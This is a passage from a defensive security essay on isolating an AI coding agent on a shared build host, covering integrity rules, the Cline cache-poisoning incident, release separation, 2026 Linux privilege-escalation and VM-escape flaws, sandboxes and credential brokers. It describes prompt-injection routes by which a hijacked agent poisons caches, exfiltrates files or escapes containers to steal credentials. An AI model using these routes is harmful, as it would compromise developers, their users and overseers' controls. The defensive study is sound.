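Preventing the agent from influencing what build does is a matter of integrity, and it needs different rules from keeping the token secret. Kenneth Biba developed integrity rules in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. He compared direct tampering to an attack with a knife and indirect tampering to poison in someone's food. On a computer, the poison is a program or data file that the victim uses without knowing an attacker prepared it.

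Biba's strict policy assigns every program and file an integrity level, written here as *il*. It then restricts three kinds of access:

- A program *s* may read a file *o* only if *il(s) ≤ il(o)*.
- A program *s* may change a file *o* only if *il(o) ≤ il(s)*.
- A program *s₁* may call on another program *s₂* only if *il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁)*.

Running a file counts as reading it, because the program takes its instructions from the file. If a program *s* reads *o₁* and then writes to *o₂*, the first two rules give *il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁)*. The same holds for any chain of such reads and writes, so information cannot reach a file with a higher level than the file it came from.

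If build has a higher level than agent, Linux permissions can enforce the rule on writing by stopping agent from writing to build's files. They don't enforce the rule on reading, and build breaks that rule every time it tests the agent's work. Biba saw the same weakness in access lists, which record who may use each file. Users can change these lists, so they cannot by themselves guarantee protection against indirect tampering.

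Under the strict policy, build could never test the agent's code, which is impractical if build is the only runner. Biba also described a "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. He thought this awkward because a program could lose access partway through its work to files it needed, and have to restart. For a build runner, that is close to the right behaviour. A job may run the agent's tests but must not publish anything afterwards, and the release can start in a fresh process.

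Somebody still has to assign the levels. When dev approves a commit, dev in effect raises the level of the agent's code, and the rules only preserve that judgement. They also can't ensure that a trusted program works correctly. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, points out that a program can introduce bad data without having read any, whereas it can leak only secrets it has read. For example, a faulty packaging tool can spoil a release built entirely from approved code.

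### Caches, temporary files and local services

Build systems often keep downloaded libraries in a cache so later jobs don't have to fetch them. An untrusted job that can write to a cache used by a release job can control some of the code the release job runs.

This happened to Cline, an AI coding tool. In December 2025 its developers added an agent that sorted incoming GitHub issues, and anyone who opened an issue could influence it. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the agent's job could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. Adnan Khan, one of the researchers who broke into PyTorch's runners, reports in *Clinejection* that the only secret directly exposed to the job was an Anthropic API key, but that the job shared a cache with Cline's nightly release. An injected instruction could make the agent fill the cache until GitHub discarded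 the legitimate entries, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load those entries and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and Cline fixed it only after he published it on February 9. While replacing the tokens, Cline deleted the wrong one for npm. Eight days later, someone used the npm token that should have been deleted to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. The only change was a script that installed another program, which was harmless. Khan had also seen signs in the build logs that somebody had tampered with the cache, though he could not tell how they had got in.

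This attack worked through the cache the two jobs shared, so they did not need to share an account or even a machine. InfoQ (2026) reported that in May 2026 attackers used a similar route against TanStack, a collection of web development libraries, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. GitHub changed the design the following month, in effect applying Biba's rule on writing to the cache. Jobs that outsiders can start may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026).

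On the example host the cache is probably a directory, so file permissions have to enforce this. If tests and releases both run as the `build` account, permissions can't give them different access. If tests have their own account, they can read a cache that `build` maintains, but `build` should never read one that the tests can change.

Temporary directories can also carry code between accounts, because every account can usually write to them. Git's April 2022 update also fixed a flaw in its Windows uninstaller, which ran from such a directory. When the highly privileged SYSTEM account ran the uninstaller, it could load code that any user had placed there, according to GitHub. Linux normally stops one account from replacing another's files in /tmp, but an attacker can still create a file first, under a name that a careless build script will use. Giving each account a private temporary directory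 avoids this.

Programs also accept commands through local network ports. Unlike a socket file, a port has no owner or permission bits, so the program behind it has to check who is connecting. Before version 1.0.216, the open-source coding agent OpenCode automatically started a server that skipped this check and let any local process run commands as OpenCode's user, according to *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* in NVD, the US vulnerability database. If dev had been running OpenCode on the example host, a malicious dependency in the build account could have used that server to read dev's SSH key. A firewall that blocks only outside connections would not have prevented this, since the request never leaves the machine.

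### From the agent's branch to a release

Suppose a prompt injection has made the agent hide a harmful command in a test script. The table traces that change through the example host's original setup, where build runs both tests and releases.

| Step | Account | What the attacker could gain | Where a check could stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits the change and pushes a branch | agent | Control over any file in that branch | The repository's host limits which branches the push token can change |
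| The runner fetches the branch and tests it | build | The publishing token and the deployment role's credentials | A person approves the run, or the tests run in an account without credentials |
| The tests leave files and processes behind | build | Influence over later jobs | Releases use nothing that the tests can write to |
| dev reviews the branch and merges it | dev | dev's own credentials, if dev tries out the code | dev reads the code first and runs it only in another account |
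| The runner builds the package | build | The token again, or an altered package | The account that builds the package has no credentials |
| The runner publishes the package | build | Access to the computers of everyone who installs it | A person approves the release and someone compares the package with its source |

The attacker can take the publishing token at the second step, before dev has looked at the change. Reviewing code only at merge is therefore too late to protect the token. A careful reviewer who downloads the branch and runs its tests from the dev account gives the agent's code access to the SSH key and the cloud profile.

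### Human review before a privileged build

GitHub requires a person to approve workflow runs on Copilot's changes, which puts a review before the second step. This prevents an injected instruction from automatically reaching a job with secrets, but a harmful change can still get through if the reviewer misses it.

GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in workflow files, which is sensible but too narrow, because a workflow can call a script anywhere in the repository, as PyTorch's weekly workflow did. Some files are also practically unreadable. The attackers who put a backdoor in the compression software xz-utils hid it in a binary archive. In its *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, advises projects not to accept compiled or otherwise opaque files from contributors.

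Waiting for approval is also annoying, particularly when an agent needs test results to correct its own mistakes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the wait slows down the work, and in March 2026 GitHub began letting administrators switch the approval off. Teams that use agents heavily will be the most tempted to switch it off, and they also have the most unreviewed code.

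It helps to have a second person approve the work. GitHub doesn't let the user who asked Copilot for a pull request approve it. The example host has only one developer, who would be approving work they requested and probably want finished.

Reviewers miss things, so a token's secrecy should not depend on them. Running the tests in an account without credentials protects the token even if nobody reads the code. Review is harder to replace for deciding whether the code should go into a release, because file permissions cannot determine that.

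### Limiting the agent to named branches

An agent's push token often lets it change any branch, including the one that releases come from. *Your agent shouldn't be you* (2026) describes how HelixML, which sells software for running coding agents, restricts this on its own Git server. Each task gets a temporary key, which the server matches to two permitted branches, one for the task's code and one for design documents. A hook on the server rejects pushes to any other branch, and the main branch is never permitted. The server later forwards accepted work to GitHub using the approver's credentials, which the agent never has.

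This stops a hijacked agent from putting code straight into a release or overwriting a colleague's branch, however the model behaves. HelixML says customers notice the loss of convenience. Another drawback of its design is that the key lasts until the task's desktop shuts down, so a task that hangs can keep its key indefinitely.

The branch restriction doesn't block a harmful test on a permitted branch, so if the runner tests every branch automatically, the agent can reach build's credentials without touching the main branch. On the example host, the agent could also bypass the restriction by changing the local main branch in the shared directory without pushing. The release job must therefore take its code from the server that enforces the restriction.

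### Building without secrets and publishing separately

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* recommends that the job with permission to publish do only two things: fetch the finished package from a separate build job and upload it. Tests, build scripts and third-party libraries then run where there is no publishing credential to steal. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) similarly recommends running the code any agent writes in a different virtual machine from that agent's secrets, because one sandbox around both leaves the secrets exposed to the code. Ubl and Arora's employer, Vercel, sells such sandboxes, but the reasoning also applies to separate accounts.

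The separation has to cover every job that holds an equivalent credential. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve its production releases. But the nightly release used tokens that could also publish production versions, so the approval requirement did not protect production releases.

The publishing job accepts the package it receives without verifying it, which is a serious weakness. In December 2024 attackers tampered with the build cache of Ultralytics, a Python project, and the project's normal workflow published the altered package. PyPI could trace those releases to the workflow because it had signed records of how they were made, which helped investigators know where to look. The records did not show that the contents were safe. A second set of malicious releases had no such records, because the attacker published them with an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked.

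A harmful change in the source code can also pass a signature check. In August 2026 somebody added an installation script and two malicious files to the main branch of a group of JavaScript packages that includes keyv. Raj (2026) reported that the project's legitimate release system published the altered packages with valid signatures. The packages in the first wave of the attack had about 515 million downloads a week, although this figure counts many overlapping installations.

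Even so, separating the jobs is worth the trouble. An attacker with a publishing token can release whatever they like until somebody revokes it, which in Cline's case took longer than the company thought. An attacker who can only alter a package has to get each change through the build, and leaves a public copy that others can find.

Comparing a package with its source code before release would also catch a file added by a poisoned cache. Cline made this comparison file by file after its incident, on npm packages it had already published. The check is easy when a package contains mostly unmodified source files. For compiled programs, the developer would need a second, independent build that produces the same output, and many projects cannot yet do that.

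### A safer release path for the example host

The developer would first give each account its own clone in place of the shared directory and have the repository's host restrict the agent's token to the agent's branches. The test account proposed after the PyTorch attack would run the tests for every branch.

Another account, **package**, would build releases. Like the test account, it would have no credentials, and it would start from a fresh clone of a commit that dev had approved. It would be separate from the test account because a process left over from a malicious test could alter the package during the build.

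The build account would then only copy the finished file to a directory of its own and upload it once dev had approved the release. It should use an upload program that the administrator installed, not a script from the repository. Some package managers, including npm, run a project's own scripts when they publish from a source directory, so build should give them the finished file. If the deployment script is in the repository, anyone who can change it can use the deployment role, so the administrator should keep an approved copy where only root can write.

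With these changes, a hijacked agent can no longer obtain the publishing token or the deployment role by altering a test. It can still get harmful code to the project's users if dev approves a harmful commit. The author of a malicious library can too, even if dev reviews every line of the project's own code, because the library runs in the package account during the release build. PyPI advises projects to pin the exact version and checksum of each library, which keeps out a newly altered version but not one that was already malicious when the project chose it.

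## Copy Fail: a kernel flaw that removes the boundary between accounts

The safer release path runs unreviewed code under accounts such as test, which hold no credentials. This protects the publishing token only while the kernel stops test from opening build's files and inspecting its processes. All accounts and containers on a machine share a kernel, so an attacker who uses a kernel flaw to become root can reach every account's credentials.

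Such a flaw is called a local privilege escalation. In April 2026 the security company Theori published an unusually reliable one, CVE-2026-31431, which it named Copy Fail.

### How an ordinary account could become root

Reading from a disk is slow, so the kernel keeps copies of recently used files in an area of memory called the page cache. When a process reads or runs a file, it normally gets the contents from there. The machine has one page cache, which its containers share.

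Copy Fail let an ordinary account change the cached copy of any file it could read, even without write permission (Im, 2026). Some system programs run as root no matter who starts them, and every account can read them. An attacker could alter the cached copy of one of these programs, start it, and become root. The file on disk stayed the same, so tools that compare it with a known good version would miss the change.

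The flaw resulted from three changes to the kernel's encryption code, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Im considers each change reasonable on its own. The 2017 change was an optimisation that made the kernel use the same memory for input and output. One encryption routine wrote four bytes past the end of its output, and after the optimisation it could write those bytes into the page cache.

Copy Fail did not depend on precise timing, unlike some earlier flaws of this type, such as Dirty Cow in 2016, which also sometimes crashed the machine. Theori ran the same short script on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16, and gained root access on all four.

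### From report to patch

Schaumann's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) traces the flaw to version 4.14 of the kernel, from 2017. The later dates come from Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*, except the deadline, which comes from Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 23 | Theori reports the flaw to the kernel's security team |
| April 1 | The fix enters the main version of Linux |
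| April 29 | Theori publishes the flaw and a working exploit |
| May 1 | CISA adds it to the US list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit |
| May 15 | Deadline for US civilian agencies to patch |

The fix was public in the kernel's source code four weeks before the flaw was announced, and a skilled attacker might have worked out the flaw from it. Most machines were not yet protected, because they run a kernel supplied by a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and each distribution has to prepare its own update. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* noted that some major distributions had not yet released one when the flaw was announced.

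UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which is high but not critical because an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. On the example host, a successful prompt injection or a malicious dependency meets that condition. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, a page by the Theori team that found the flaw, puts shared development machines, build runners and agent sandboxes in its highest priority group for patching, and single-user laptops in its lowest. The example host belongs in the highest group even though it has only one human user.

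### Later flaws in 2026

On May 7, eight days after Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the kernel's networking code that also allowed changes to cached files. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, Kim published before a patch was available because the agreed period of secrecy had broken down. Some administrators had disabled the faulty encryption module to protect their machines from Copy Fail, but this did not protect them from Dirty Frag.

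TechRadar's *Another major Linux security issue uncovered* reported that another networking flaw, Fragnesia, followed in May and needed a separate patch. DirtyClone came in June and was the fourth flaw of the Dirty Frag family in six weeks, according to Paganini's *DirtyClone* (2026). In all of them, the kernel treated a file's memory as part of a network packet, then wrote to it instead of making a copy.

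The Dirty Frag fix also missed at least one other way to get the same result. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw known only as ZDI-CAN-33367, which became public in October with a working exploit and no merged fix. The support company TuxCare used the exploit to become root on several versions of AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian and Ubuntu.

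Other flaws did not involve the page cache. One, present since November 2016, was in the kernel function that decides whether one process may inspect another. That check normally keeps agent from reading build's environment. iTnews' *Another serious Linux local privesc bug surfaces* reports that Qualys used the flaw from an ordinary account to read password hashes, steal SSH keys and run commands as root.

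Linuxiac's *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel GhostLock Flaw Lets Local Users Gain Root* reports that GhostLock, published in July, dated from 2011 and let attackers escape from containers. Antipov (2026) reports in *18 лет в ядре Linux* that SCTPhantom was 18 years old and also let attackers escape from containers.

### AI-assisted discovery

Theori found Copy Fail with Xint Code, its AI tool for finding security flaws, in a scan that took about an hour. The scan relied on an observation by the researcher Taeyang Lee, who had noticed that ordinary programs could pass cached files to the kernel's encryption code. Xint Code's instructions included this observation, and the tool searched the whole encryption subsystem for places where passing cached files this way could cause harm. The scan also found other serious flaws, including another way to become root.

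According to InfoQ, kernel maintainers told Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, that their security lists were receiving five to ten valid reports a day. Carlini had found five kernel flaws by running Claude Code on each source file in turn.

AI tools have also found kernel flaws that an attacker can exploit over the network, without an account. In October Anthropic exploited one in the kernel's TCP code to run commands as root on servers that use the Multipath TCP extension. Ubuntu and Red Hat had no fixes when The Hacker News published *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Cybernews' *NFS vulnerability exposes Linux file servers to root takeover* describes NFS2ROOT, a 12-year-old flaw in the kernel's file server that the security company OpenSec found with its AI system and published in November.

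These tools still miss some flaws. SC Media's *'Bad Epoll' vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android* describes a local flaw that a researcher found by hand. Anthropic's Mythos model had already found a related flaw in the same section of code but missed this one.

Many of these flaws were a decade old or more, so the run of discoveries doesn't mean that Linux became less secure in 2026. Finding and fixing them should eventually make the kernel safer. In the meantime, each published flaw gives less skilled attackers a method they can use on any unpatched machine.

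### Estimating the exposure

Suppose researchers publish *n* flaws a year that let an ordinary account become root, and a machine stays vulnerable to each one for *d* days, until it restarts with a fixed kernel. If these periods don't overlap, the machine is exposed for about *n × d* days a year. With *n* = 3 and *d* = 16, that is 48 days, so an attacker who hijacked the agent on a random day would have about a 13% chance of finding the machine vulnerable to a published flaw.

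The 16 days run from Copy Fail's publication to the deadline for US agencies, so the estimate describes an administrator who just meets that deadline. Stanescu (2026) reports in *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available* that the first Ubuntu updates for DirtyClone came 10 days after the public record of the flaw. An installed update doesn't take effect until the machine restarts, because the old kernel keeps running. Linuxiac advises administrators to check which version is running.

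An estimate of three flaws a year now looks low. There have been nine in 2026, counting Dirty Frag's pair as one: Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia, DirtyClone, ZDI-CAN-33367, the process-inspection flaw, GhostLock, SCTPhantom and Bad Epoll. With the same *d*, *n × d* is 144 days, or 39% of the year.

That figure is somewhat too high, because the periods overlap. Copy Fail's 16 days ended on May 15 and Dirty Frag's began on May 7, so together they cover 24 days, not 32. If publication dates were random and independent, the expected share of the year would be 1 − (1 − *d*/365)ⁿ, which is 33% for nine flaws. Some flaws also affect only certain machines. Bad Epoll, for example, requires kernel version 6.4 or later.

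Even so, for any given set of flaws this is a lower bound on the time a machine is vulnerable, because the count starts only when a flaw becomes public. Copy Fail had been exploitable since 2017. Anyone who found it privately could have used it at any time before it became public, and nobody knows whether anyone did. People do sometimes discover the same flaw separately. TechRadar's *Linux users beware* credits NFS2ROOT to Jérémy Jean of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, who submitted a fix in August 2026, while OpenSec reported the flaw in September.

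The estimate measures the opportunity for theft. The chance of an actual theft is lower by an unknown amount, because an attacker must first get code running on the machine and then decide the credentials are worth the trouble. CISA listed Copy Fail because it had evidence of attacks, but Microsoft had at that point seen only preliminary testing, according to Borecraft. Mascellino reported no known attacks using ZDI-CAN-33367 in the days after its release.

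### Containers and system-call filters

Stronger isolation than a separate account provides requires sharing less with the host. Containers hide the host's files and processes but still use its kernel. For *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), Lin, Lei and colleagues collected 223 public exploits that might work against containers. They ran 88 of them on ordinary Linux and then in Docker with its default settings, where 50 still worked.

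Containers did much better against the 37 exploits meant to give the attacker root. Only four worked. Linux divides an administrator's powers into 38 capabilities, and the others failed mainly because Docker gave root inside a container only 14 of them. When the researchers added one more capability, for managing the network, 11 exploits worked. Hiding files and devices and limiting resources would have stopped only about a fifth of the 37.

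These results probably overstate how well containers protect against attacks today. The researchers ran exploits that other people had written for ordinary Linux, but an attacker who knows the target is a container can adapt the method. Copy Fail also affected the page cache that all containers share, so a change made in one container could alter a program used by another or by the host.

Docker also filters system calls by default, as Android does for its apps, but Docker's filter has to allow most calls so that ordinary software works. The post *Dirty Frag* reports that the public exploit gained root in under two seconds in a Docker container with the filter on, because the filter allowed every call the exploit needed. This was one informal test, but the explanation fits how the filter works.

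A stricter filter can help when the administrator knows what to block. Theori recommends blocking untrusted programs from the kernel's encryption interface, even on a patched machine, because few programs need it. Blocking that interface would have stopped Copy Fail but not GhostLock, which was in code that handles locks between threads. The sandboxes that Codex and Claude Code use on Linux also depend on the host's kernel.

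### gVisor and microVMs

Google's gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between a container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own full kernel and page cache. A program called a virtual machine monitor runs it, usually with KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that supports virtual machines. Amazon's Firecracker is a widely used monitor.

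*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products built on these technologies. Firecracker's filter allowed it to make 55 different system calls to the host, and gVisor's allowed 84. The container product had no filter, partly because it ran containers in Docker's privileged mode. Allowing fewer calls exposes less of the host's kernel to an attacker, but the number of calls doesn't show how many flaws the exposed part contains.

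They also counted published flaws over the 24 months to May 2026. runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, had four, all of which could let an attacker escape the container. gVisor had three, none of which allowed an escape. Firecracker had two, both affecting the host. The Linux kernel had about 3,500, but its developers assign an identifier to almost any bug that might affect security, so most of these would not let an attacker become root.

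The table compares what each boundary shares and what Copy Fail would have given an attacker behind it.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Result of Copy Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Kernel, page cache and much of the file system | Root on the host |
| Container | Kernel and page cache | A route to the host and other containers |
| Container with a stricter filter | Part of the kernel, and the page cache | Blocked if the filter excludes the encryption interface |
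| gVisor | The limited set of host calls that gVisor makes | Generally blocked, because gVisor does not pass the request on |
| MicroVM | The monitor, KVM and some of the host's networking code | Root inside the microVM only |

E2B, which rents out Firecracker sandboxes for agents, said this separation protected it from Copy Fail. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape from Firecracker. E2B has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the design supports it.

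### Escapes from virtual machines

*SideKernel* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents and makes a general case for microVMs. It argues that an agent inside a microVM cannot reach the host's kernel, so an attacker would have to escape through the monitor. This claim is too strong, because packets from a microVM's network connection still pass through the host's kernel.

iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes how Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai used a flaw called PwnEscape in October 2026 to go from inside a Firecracker microVM to root on the host. The host's networking code mishandled certain packets. The team's main tool was an OpenAI model, and the research cost less than $700 in model fees.

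Yibelo ran Firecracker as root without its "jailer", which normally gives the monitor few rights and a restricted view of the host. The jailer would have limited what the attacker could do after taking over the monitor. The problem did not affect Amazon's own services. Other operators had to patch the host and restart it, because nothing inside a microVM could fix the problem.

Firecracker has had flaws too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes one that let a root user inside the microVM crash the monitor or possibly run code on the host, though that required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel.

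Three more escapes in 2026 were in KVM:

- **Januscape**, in July, worked on both Intel and AMD processors. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).
- **Zapscape**, in August, could let an attacker who controlled the guest's kernel run commands as root on the host, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.
- **CVE-2026-99312**, in November, affected AMD machines. Researchers used it to read about 127 GB of memory on a host belonging to the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*.

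All three flaws required nested virtualisation, a feature that lets a virtual machine run virtual machines of its own. The code behind Januscape is normally inactive on ordinary guests (trackr.live, 2026). An administrator who doesn't offer the feature to untrusted guests avoids all three.

Without nested virtualisation, microVMs had three flaws in 2026 (two in Firecracker, plus PwnEscape), compared with nine for separate accounts. The real difference is probably larger, because each of the three required extra conditions or gave an attacker only limited access. However, many products let programs run as root inside the microVM, so an attacker may not need a separate flaw to gain root there.

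This advantage also depends on updating the monitor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the microVM product arrakis had kept the same monitor version for 471 days, despite two serious flaws. E2B's default for self-hosting customers had not changed for 399 days. The container product they tested had current fixes for runc. A developer who chooses a microVM for its stronger boundary should check how quickly the supplier passes on updates.

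### What the stronger boundaries cost

A separate account adds almost no delay. A container adds little to a long job, but setting it up can take longer than running a very short task. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter sandbox, describes containers and microVMs as disproportionate for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Coding agents run many such commands, but they can keep one container or microVM open for a whole session.

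How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, measured an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds each time an agent opened a network connection. The model then took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the delay would not be noticeable. Builds are less suited to gVisor because they open and write many small files. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, and *Sandlock* adds that some build tools rely on details of Linux that gVisor may not reproduce.

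MicroVMs run ordinary Linux software with fewer compatibility problems. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker for its agent system because it starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. But each virtual machine needs its own memory and a second kernel that somebody has to keep up to date. The developer also has to decide how files get in and out. Giving a microVM write access to the shared repository would bring back the risk that build runs code the agent has altered.

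### Patching and separating the example host

On the example host, a hijacked agent could use any of these nine flaws to get all six credentials, if the flaw is unpatched and works on the host's kernel. The additional accounts wouldn't prevent this, because a malicious test could exploit the kernel as easily from the test account as from the build account.

The easiest improvement is to shorten *d*. The administrator can install kernel updates automatically and restart the machine soon afterwards, which is easier here than on a server with many users. When no update exists, disabling the faulty part of the kernel may help, but the administrator needs to check the side effects. For ZDI-CAN-33367, the suggested measure was restricting user namespaces for ordinary accounts. Docker's rootless mode needs those namespaces, so a developer who had adopted it to avoid giving the build account root-equivalent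 rights would have had to choose between rootless mode and the restriction.

Faster patching doesn't protect against flaws that are still secret, so the developer should also move the programs that run strangers' code off the shared kernel, starting with the agent and the tests. The host is already a virtual machine, so it can run microVMs only if the cloud provider offers nested virtualisation. If that isn't available, gVisor is an option for the agent. It would be simpler to rent a second virtual machine for the agent and a third for the tests. If a hijacked agent then used a flaw like Copy Fail to become root, the only credentials on its machine would be the agent's own two.

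Vercel, whose million-dollar security contest led to PwnEscape, points out that an agent doesn't have to break out of a microVM if one forgotten network path is open. On the example host, that path could lead to the metadata service. The firewall rule that reserves the service for build matches the user ID of the sending process, but the host normally forwards a microVM's packets without a local user ID. The administrator would need a separate rule to stop the microVM from requesting the deployment role's credentials. A second rented machine avoids this problem if the administrator gives it no role of its own.

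## Credential brokers: letting an agent use a key it cannot read

Even on a machine of its own, an agent needs its model API key and push token, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can copy both. A credential broker is a separate process that holds credentials and performs authenticated actions for a client, such as the agent, that never sees them. An attacker who controls the client can still send requests to the broker, but can't copy the credentials and use them elsewhere.

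### ssh-agent and factotum

ssh-agent, which signs with SSH keys without releasing them, is an early example. In 2022 Miller, in *SSH agent restriction*, explained that OpenSSH's developers keep the program deliberately simple because it holds such sensitive material.

Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent misuse. Users can forward access to ssh-agent to a remote server to log in from there to a third machine. An attacker who controls that server gets full use of the keys, and according to Miller attackers exploit this frequently. OpenSSH 8.9 therefore let users restrict a key to named servers. Before a login, the SSH client sends proof of which server it has connected to, signed with that server's own key, to ssh-agent. ssh-agent refuses to sign if the server isn't on the key's list, and an attacker cannot forge the final destination. OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent*, a specification that comes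 with the software, still includes the restriction. When the feature appeared, restricted keys could sign only logins, because other data, such as a Git commit, doesn't name a destination.

*Security in Plan 9* (Cox, Grosse and colleagues, 2002) applies the same idea to many protocols. In Plan 9, a research operating system from Bell Labs, a program called factotum holds a user's keys and runs authentication protocols for other programs. A mail program, for example, passes messages between factotum and the mail server without needing to understand them. If a protocol turns out to be faulty, developers fix factotum without changing the mail program.

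factotum never releases a secret, with one exception: some services expect the password itself, so it has to hand the password over. Bearer tokens cause the same difficulty today, because a client sends the whole token with each request. A broker for such tokens can't just return an answer for the agent to pass on. It has to send the request itself.

The designers also changed Plan 9's kernel so that factotum could close its memory to other processes, including those of the same user. They recognised that an attacker could still use factotum to log in. For keys that protect something like a bank account, they added a "confirm" setting, which requires the user to approve each use.

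### CapSeal

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker designed for AI agents. The agent receives a handle, an identifier that stands for permission to perform one kind of action. The handle works only in the session for which the broker issued it, so an attacker gains nothing by copying it to another machine. A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent opens a session, and the broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system.
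2. The agent requests permission for a kind of action, such as sending data to one path on one web host.
3. The broker checks this against its policy and grants the permission, denies it or requires further approval.
4. The agent sends the handle with the content of the action.
5. The broker checks that the session and handle are valid, that the message isn't a repeat of an earlier one, and that nobody has revoked the permission. It also checks the expiry time and the number of uses left.
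6. It applies the policy again, along with detailed rules for that kind of action. Only then does it add the credential, perform the action and record it in a log.

For web requests, the rules cover the method, host, path, headers and size. The broker also checks the body against a schema of permitted fields and their types, and removes credentials from the response.

It also rejects any authorization header that the agent supplies. Otherwise an attacker could include their own API key in an injected instruction and have the agent upload files to the attacker's account at the same permitted host.

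For SSH, CapSeal's broker logs in itself and runs a command that matches an approved template, instead of handing out signatures as ssh-agent does. The permission fixes the host, the user, the number of arguments and the amount of output, and the broker checks the server's host key against a stored copy. Developers who rely on forwarding ssh-agent would have to change how they work. The protection also depends on the template, since the arguments to an approved shell can do almost anything.

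Jin and colleagues set four goals: the agent never obtains the secret, every use follows the policy, nobody can replay an old request, and the log reveals tampering. All four depend on the operating system keeping processes apart and correctly identifying the process at the other end of a socket, and on the attacker not having root. A flaw like Copy Fail would break these conditions.

The security tests used six scripted scenarios and compared CapSeal with two setups that gave the agent its secrets directly.

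| Outcome | Secrets given directly | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web API key disclosed when a prompt asked for it | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key disclosed when a prompt asked for it | 0% | 0% |
| Credential used for a forbidden host, path or command | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate request completed | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row shows a security improvement, and it is almost guaranteed, because an agent without a key cannot disclose one. The third row should be the real test of the broker's rules, but it gives no evidence that they prevented misuse, because nothing went wrong in the unprotected setups either. The prompts were also fixed, so no attacker could adapt to the broker. CapSeal added little delay, with a median of about 0.15 milliseconds for a web request and 0.21 milliseconds for an SSH command.

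### Credential proxies and a vendor's test of its own vault

Many existing programs won't start without a key, so *Tracekit Box* gives the agent's microVM a random placeholder. The program sends the placeholder in its requests as if it were the key, and a proxy on the host swaps in the real one. The proxy makes this swap in only one header and only for exact host names. It has to decrypt that traffic, so it creates its own certificate authority, which is valid only for those hosts. It also removes the key from responses, in case a service repeats it in an error message.

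An audit of a healthcare company's nine agents found 12 API keys in one agent's shell startup file. It also found that every account on the machine could read another agent's configuration file, which was full of credentials. The design in *Caging the Agents* addresses this by moving the keys to a proxy in a neighbouring container, which adds them to outgoing requests and limits the rate, size and destination of those requests.

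*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker made by the researchers' employer, Corvic AI. Code in Corvic's sandbox gets only the name of a "connector", a record that ties a credential to one service. When the code sends a request to that service, the vault adds the credential outside the sandbox.

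The team ran two experiments on September 27, 2026, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, a database of economic statistics. They wrote down the expected security result of each probe in advance, and all 16 probes, in seven categories, gave that result:

- The code found no credential in its 20 environment variables, in its environment file under /proc or at 12 common file locations.
- It could not reach the metadata services of Amazon's or Google's cloud.
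- It made an authenticated request to GitHub without supplying a credential.
- Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no sign of the credential, and OpenAI's API rejected a request for lack of one.

The successful GitHub request makes the other results more convincing, because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. The FRED request failed because the vault's configuration put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address, so only one of the two connectors worked. The team scored this failure separately from the security probes, which is fair because nothing leaked.

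These are useful checks of one configuration, but they don't show how the vault would withstand an attack. Kenney and colleagues did not test prompt injection, redirects or a malicious service behind a connector. They also used their own judgement to score eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on five-point scales. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the one for a connector with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15.

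### Agent Authenticator: hardware keys and signed limits

A broker that holds bearer tokens is a valuable target because anyone who breaks into it can copy them. The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, would replace most of these tokens with private keys in a security chip that doesn't let software copy them. The design borrows from passkeys, a sign-in method in which a phone or laptop holds a separate key for each website.

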